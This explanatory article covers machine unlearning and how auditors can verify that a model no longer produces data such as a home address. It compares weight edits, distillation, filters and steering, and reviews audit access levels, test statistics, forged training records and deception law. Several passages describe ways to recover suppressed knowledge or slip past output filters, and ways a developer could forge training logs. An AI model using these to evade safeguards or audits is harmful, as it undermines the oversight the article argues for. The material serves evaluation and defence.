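Some newer methods are much more robust. One approach is to restore the predictions a model made on the forget set before it learned the material. In the experiments of *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), methods that did this ended up about twice as close to the retrained reference as methods that only made the material less likely. The developer needs a copy of the model from before it was trained on the data, which may not exist if the address was in the training data from the start.

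In distillation, a more drastic method, a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used two students and a teacher that had not been trained on the forbidden material. One student started with weights from a model that had learned the material, and the other with random weights. Both learned to give almost the same outputs as the teacher. When the researchers then trained all three models on the forbidden material, the student that had started with the other model's weights learned it quickly, while the student that had started with random weights took about as long as the teacher.

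A developer can edit a model so that it stops giving the address, then distill it into a student with random weights. The student learns the edited model's behavior without inheriting the weights that encoded the address. Many companies already distill their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the extra cost may be modest for them. For everyone else, distillation is far more expensive than an ordinary edit. If the edited model still gives the address during distillation, the student could learn it too.

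Sondej and Yang try to make weight edits more precise. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" because it has lost the link between France and Paris, or because its grasp of the word "capital" has weakened. Ordinary edits do a lot of the second kind of damage. Later training on other capitals restores the model's grasp of the word, which makes it more likely to say "Paris" again. Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), finds the directions that activations and training signals share across many texts and removes them before calculating each weight change, leaving mostly what is specific to the fact. They also stop editing as soon as the model's performance on ordinary text worsens by 0.1%, because they found that forgetting after that point is usually reversible.

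CIR took less than three seconds of computing per fact on one chip. After an attack with related facts, it had reduced accuracy 80 times more than the best older method on biology and 30 times more on cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because almost none of the older methods' effect survived the attack.

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), builds on a similar idea. They sorted the directions in a model's activations by how much the activations vary along them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. According to their theory, the share of a change that an attacker reverses along direction k is roughly

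1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If cσ_k² is 1 for a major direction and 0.01 for a minor one, three steps reverse 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second. MCU therefore pushes the edit into the minor directions.

The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP before and after the attack described above. MLP Breaking is the basic editing method. Xiao and colleagues add CIR to it, and then MCU. Guessing would score about 25%.

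| Method | Cybersecurity, edited | Cybersecurity, attacked | Biology, edited | Biology, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 (unedited) | – | 64.0 (unedited) | – |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

With both additions, the biology score stayed near guessing after the attack, and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. Without CIR, MCU lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack only from 55.8% to 52.0%.

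These are the best results here for editing a finished model, but they have limits. Sondej and Yang tested their method on 112 biology facts and 165 cybersecurity facts, and they expect real safety to require orders of magnitude more. They assume that whatever is common across texts is harmless, which works for isolated facts but not for tendencies such as deceptiveness. The method should work well for a home address, but the developer would have to unlearn the address in each language because the overlap between languages is weak. Xiao and colleagues did not test MCU against jailbreaks or compression.

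### Should robustness decide the question?

Many weight edits also only suppress behavior. RMU changes the weights, but they still hold most of the knowledge, and brief training on other facts brings it out. It would be odd to say that a developer who uses RMU has changed the model in a way that matters but one who uses an excellent filter has not. One could therefore judge both methods by how much effort it takes to get the behavior back, rather than by whether the weights changed.

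This has the advantage of putting filters and edits on the same scale. A developer can't improve its score by moving a steering vector from one file to another if an attacker can undo both versions equally easily. It is also closer to what the person who complained cares about.

The answer, however, depends on the attacker. Anthropic's classifiers work far better than safety training alone against users of a website, but they do nothing against a thief who has the weights. CIR and MCU would take the thief some work to overcome. A claim about robustness therefore has to include the attacker's access and budget, and it can become false when someone invents a better attack.

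A more basic objection to using robustness as the test is that a duty to delete may not depend on how hard recovery is. Locking a paper file in a vault doesn't fulfill a duty to destroy it, however secure the vault is. The order against Everalbum would have applied even if nobody could extract a photo from its models, and the Munich court treated lyrics in the weights as copies in their own right.

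Other duties take into account how hard recovery is. If an edit survived every realistic attack, including attacks by people with the weights, the edited model could meet the EDPB's test for an anonymous model even if it didn't match a retrained one. The vault comparison also becomes less convincing as recovery gets harder, since destroying the key to an encrypted file can count as deletion.

For a safety commitment, robustness is a better criterion than a changed file, because the commitment is meant to keep people from getting dangerous help. For a duty to delete, robustness is more useful as evidence than as the criterion, and a test of it means little without a comparison to a model retrained without the address. Any model can learn an address it is taught. But if the edited and retrained models are both trained on the same list of other people's addresses, and only the edited one starts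 to answer "14 Elm Street", the edit did not remove that address.

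## What an auditor can truthfully claim

Many auditors have only an account on the service, so they can't train models for comparison. They can still sign a statement if it claims no more than they can check with that access. The table lists four kinds of statement, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Example | Access needed | Evidence needed | Can a wrapper support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
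| Test claim | "The service did not give out the address in our tests." | An ordinary account | The prompts, the replies and how the auditor chose the prompts | Yes |
| Resistance claim | "With these settings, the service withstood 500 hours of attack by people who could only send text." | An account and the exact settings | A log of serious attempts by skilled people | Yes, against people who have to go through it |
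| Inability claim | "This model cannot give the address." | The weights, with every wrapper off, and the means to train them further | Failed attempts by every known method | No |
| Removal claim | "The address no longer influences the model." | The training data, code and records | Proof of how the developer made the model | No |

A harder claim doesn't always imply the easier ones. The retraining developer's model may satisfy the removal claim and still guess the address. A badly damaged model may be unable to give the address even though the training data still influences it.

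### What an auditor can't see through the service

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sorts audits by the auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

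After a black-box audit of the four services, the auditor has a list of prompts and replies for each. A developer with a good enough wrapper could produce the same list as the developer who retrained, so the list can't show which of them changed its model. A longer list might expose a clumsy wrapper, as happened when ChatGPT broke off at certain names, but it can't rule out a good one. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access prevents an auditor from studying a filter separately from the rest of the system. They also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

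Black-box tests are still necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they are the minimum for an informative audit, because they show how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who examined only the weights file could miss that someone had forgotten to switch on a filter.

The simplest way to separate the model's behavior from the wrapper's effect is to ask the same questions with the wrapper on and off. The auditor also has to know that no other wrapper is still running, which requires access to the code that runs the service.

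Developers worry that this much access could leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors an interface that lets them run any analysis but not copy the weights, or having them work in a secure room on the developer's premises. They compare the secure room to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sites in person.

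### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the auditor sends the filtering developer's service 3,000 requests, chosen at random from the kind that users send, and the address never appears. If the service fails at a rate p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If no test produces a leak, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 leaks in a million similar requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean tests.

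The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and resemble the ones users will send later. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each 100 times, and the filter nearly always treats rewordings alike, the evidence is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. The upper bound for 30 clean tests is about 9.5%.

The bound also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Suppose the filter fails whenever someone asks in Portuguese for the house number written out in words, and that one ordinary request in 100,000 takes this form. A set of 3,000 random tests would have about a 97% chance of including no such request. But someone who discovers the weakness can make the filter fail 100% of the time by phrasing every request this way.

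To claim that a system resists attack, the auditor must recruit people to try to get the address. The auditor should state who they were, what access they had, how long they worked and what counted as success. Anthropic's tests of its production classifiers support such a claim. The auditor can make it about a wrapped model as well as a retrained one, because it covers a particular configuration and type of attacker. But the hours of testing don't give the probability that an attack will succeed, and the next attacker might succeed within a few hours.

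### When an auditor may write "cannot"

A claim that a model is unable to do something covers every prompt and every way of running the model, so the auditor has to test the weights with all wrappers off. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They recommend training the model further to look for dormant abilities, as in the restoration tests that exposed many weight edits. They also suggest checking whether a classifier can find the relevant information in the activations. If it can't, that is stronger evidence of inability than a series of good replies, though they acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

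Even after all of this, failing to get the address from a model does not prove that the model cannot give it. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss went further than most audits could, and they had the same limit. An auditor should usually write, "With every wrapper off, we could not get this model to give the address, using these methods and this budget." None of the three developers who used wrappers could get even that statement, because with the wrappers off, their models give the address when someone asks for it.

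### The same weights, with or without the address

An auditor with the weights might hope to support a removal claim by inspecting them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why this can't work. Training can arrive at the same weights with or without a particular piece of data. Their argument runs as follows:

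1. Training software changes the weights in many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average.
2. Different batches can have the same average. Suppose a batch contains the web page with the address, and its three pages would change one weight by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.2. Three other pages that would change it by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 also average 0.2.
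3. If the software had used the second batch, the weight would have ended the step at the same value, and the next step would have started from the same place.
4. Suppose there is a substitute batch like this for every step that used the page. Then there is a possible training run that never touches the page and ends with exactly the same file.
5. The file is therefore one that training could have produced either way, and nothing in it shows which way the developer took.

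A real model has billions of weights, and the averages have to match on all of them at once. Large batches make a close match more likely, because averages over many examples vary less. If σ² is the total variance of the change that a single example would make, the chance that the average for a batch of b examples lies at least a distance t from the overall mean is at most

σ² / (b t²)

With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 0.1% for batches of 100,000, so two very large batches will usually produce nearly the same step.

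Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To replace a batch containing an unwanted image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose training step was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the distance between the resulting weights was about one millionth. Digits are well suited to this method because thousands of them look alike, but a page containing a rare address would probably be harder to replace.

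The result undermines any definition of removal that requires only that training without the data could have produced these weights. A developer could meet such a definition by doing nothing. It could also substitute the forged batches into the record of its original training run and present the altered record as proof that it had retrained.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that the forged record is easier to detect than Thudi and colleagues feared. A verifier can repeat each recorded step and compare the weights. Small differences are normal because different chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. But existing forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding valid training examples that match a step exactly may be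 computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows mathematically that, under its assumptions, a randomly drawn example will almost never work as a forgery, so a cheat would have to engineer the data.

These replies make it harder to fake a training record. They don't show that an auditor can confirm removal by inspecting the final file, because the verifier catches the forgery by repeating the training steps. In that sense they support Thudi and colleagues' conclusion that a developer can only show that it followed a particular procedure, under outside scrutiny.

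### Auditing the procedure

For the retraining developer, the auditor would search the training data for the address, confirm that training started from random weights, and check that the recorded steps lead to the model now in service. Spot-checking the steps gives weak protection. If the page appeared in 20 of 100,000 steps, an auditor who repeated 50 at random would have only about a 1% chance of hitting one of the 20. It is safer to supervise the run from the start and to keep a hash of the old weights file, which would at least reveal a "new" model identical to the old one.

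Some developers may object to showing anyone their data. With a zero-knowledge proof, they can prove that they carried out a computation without revealing its inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies these proofs to unlearning and proposes defenses against two published forging methods.

The developer can also choose a procedure that is easier to audit. Thudi and colleagues describe one that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model trained on that data. With 20 equal parts, this takes about a twentieth as much computation as full retraining. Other methods edit the finished model and include a proof that the result resembles a retrained one. Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all of these methods were built for models that sort inputs into categories,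 and don't directly apply to generative models.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes a test for deletion procedures. The auditor sets aside some batches of data, picks half of them at random, trains a model on that half and the permanent data, and then runs the deletion procedure on the chosen batches. The auditor then uses the resulting model to guess which batches were used in training and then deleted, and which were never used, and may skip the doubtful ones. The auditor repeats this several times. If deletion is perfect, the guesses should be right about half the time. A better score gives a lower bound on ε, which measures how far the procedure falls short of retraining.

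In tests on small images and text by Shakespeare, the lower limits on ε were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee and didn't contradict that guarantee. For the popular methods without one, the lower limits often exceeded 50. An ε of 50 gives no meaningful guarantee, because it would allow some outcomes to be about 5 × 10^21 times more likely after deletion than after retraining.

A blacklist filter would fail this test even if the auditor could see only its outputs, because it would refuse questions about the forgotten batches and answer questions about batches the model never saw. The auditor can detect this difference because the test repeats the whole procedure with data whose history the auditor knows. Each repetition includes a training run, so the test takes a lot of compute. A good result doesn't prove the claim, but only fails to disprove it. Marino and colleagues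 note that for large models nobody can directly measure how far a model is from a retrained one, so researchers rely on substitutes such as accuracy scores and membership inference attacks.

### What the audit report has to record

A finding about a wrapped service can become outdated overnight, so readers need to know exactly what the auditor examined. A useful report would record:

- the version of the model, identified by a hash of its weights file, along with any adapters
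- every wrapper and its settings, such as a filter's threshold or a steering vector's strength and layer
- which tests ran with the wrappers off, and whether the developer refused to allow any
- how the auditor chose the prompts, how often each one ran, and the rule for picking tokens
- what access the auditor had, which Casper and colleagues consider necessary for interpreting any result
- which events would void the finding

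Which events make a claim outdated depends on the claim. A test claim stays true because it describes something that happened, but it loses its relevance when the service changes. A resistance claim lapses if the developer changes a threshold, compresses the model, trains it further or opens an interface without the wrapper. It also lapses if the weights leak or someone publishes a better attack. A removal claim still holds after any of these events, unless the further training includes the address.

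### The law on misleading claims

A developer can mislead people without writing anything false. US law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, and under the FTC's 1983 policy statement this includes deception by omission. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

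The filtering developer would take a risk by saying "We have deleted your address", since most people would think the company no longer has it. Everalbum was ordered to destroy its models in a case that also involved a broken promise to delete data. "Our model does not disclose your address" is less clearly wrong, but it leaves out the filter, which someone deciding whether to take the matter further might well want to know about.

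TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000 after the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. An auditor who certifies a model after testing only the service has a similar problem, because the certificate implies tests of the model that the auditor didn't run.

California's SB 53 has a narrower rule for frontier developers. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For the largest developers, it also covers statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The rule covers claims about a filter on weapons instructions, but not claims about one that blocks a home address. A developer that wrote "our model lacks this capability",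 knowing that only the filter stopped the model from giving weapons instructions, would have trouble using the exemption.

### The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire

These distinctions will soon matter in practice. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

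The promise comes from an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditors have no binding deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

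"Monitor model safety" sounds as if it could lead to an inability claim, while assessing whether controls work, including wrappers, leads more naturally to a resistance claim. A favorable report could therefore be accurate about a company's filters even if the public learns little from it about what the company's weights can do. How much the public learns will depend on the access each company grants, which the accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, do not specify.

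### Eight statements about one address

An auditor of the four services in the running example might be asked to sign any of the statements below. The figures and dates are invented.

| Developer | Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | "The model does not disclose the address." | "With the output filter on, the service gave the address in none of 3,000 randomly chosen requests. With the filter off, the model gave it whenever we asked directly. We did not test deliberate attacks." |
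| Steering | "The developer has corrected the model, which no longer knows the address." | "At its current strength, the steering vector makes the service refuse requests for the address. Skilled testers who could only send text failed to get it in 200 hours. The weights are unchanged, and the address returns when the strength is zero." |
| Rectifying | "The model has unlearned the address." | "A separate module rewrites replies that contain the address. The original model still produces it, and the developer keeps the address on file so that the module can recognize it." |
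| Retraining | "The model can never produce the address." | "The developer deleted every copy of the address that it and we could find, then trained a new model from random weights under our supervision. The new model may still guess the address or repeat it from a prompt. The developer will destroy the old weights by 1 March." |
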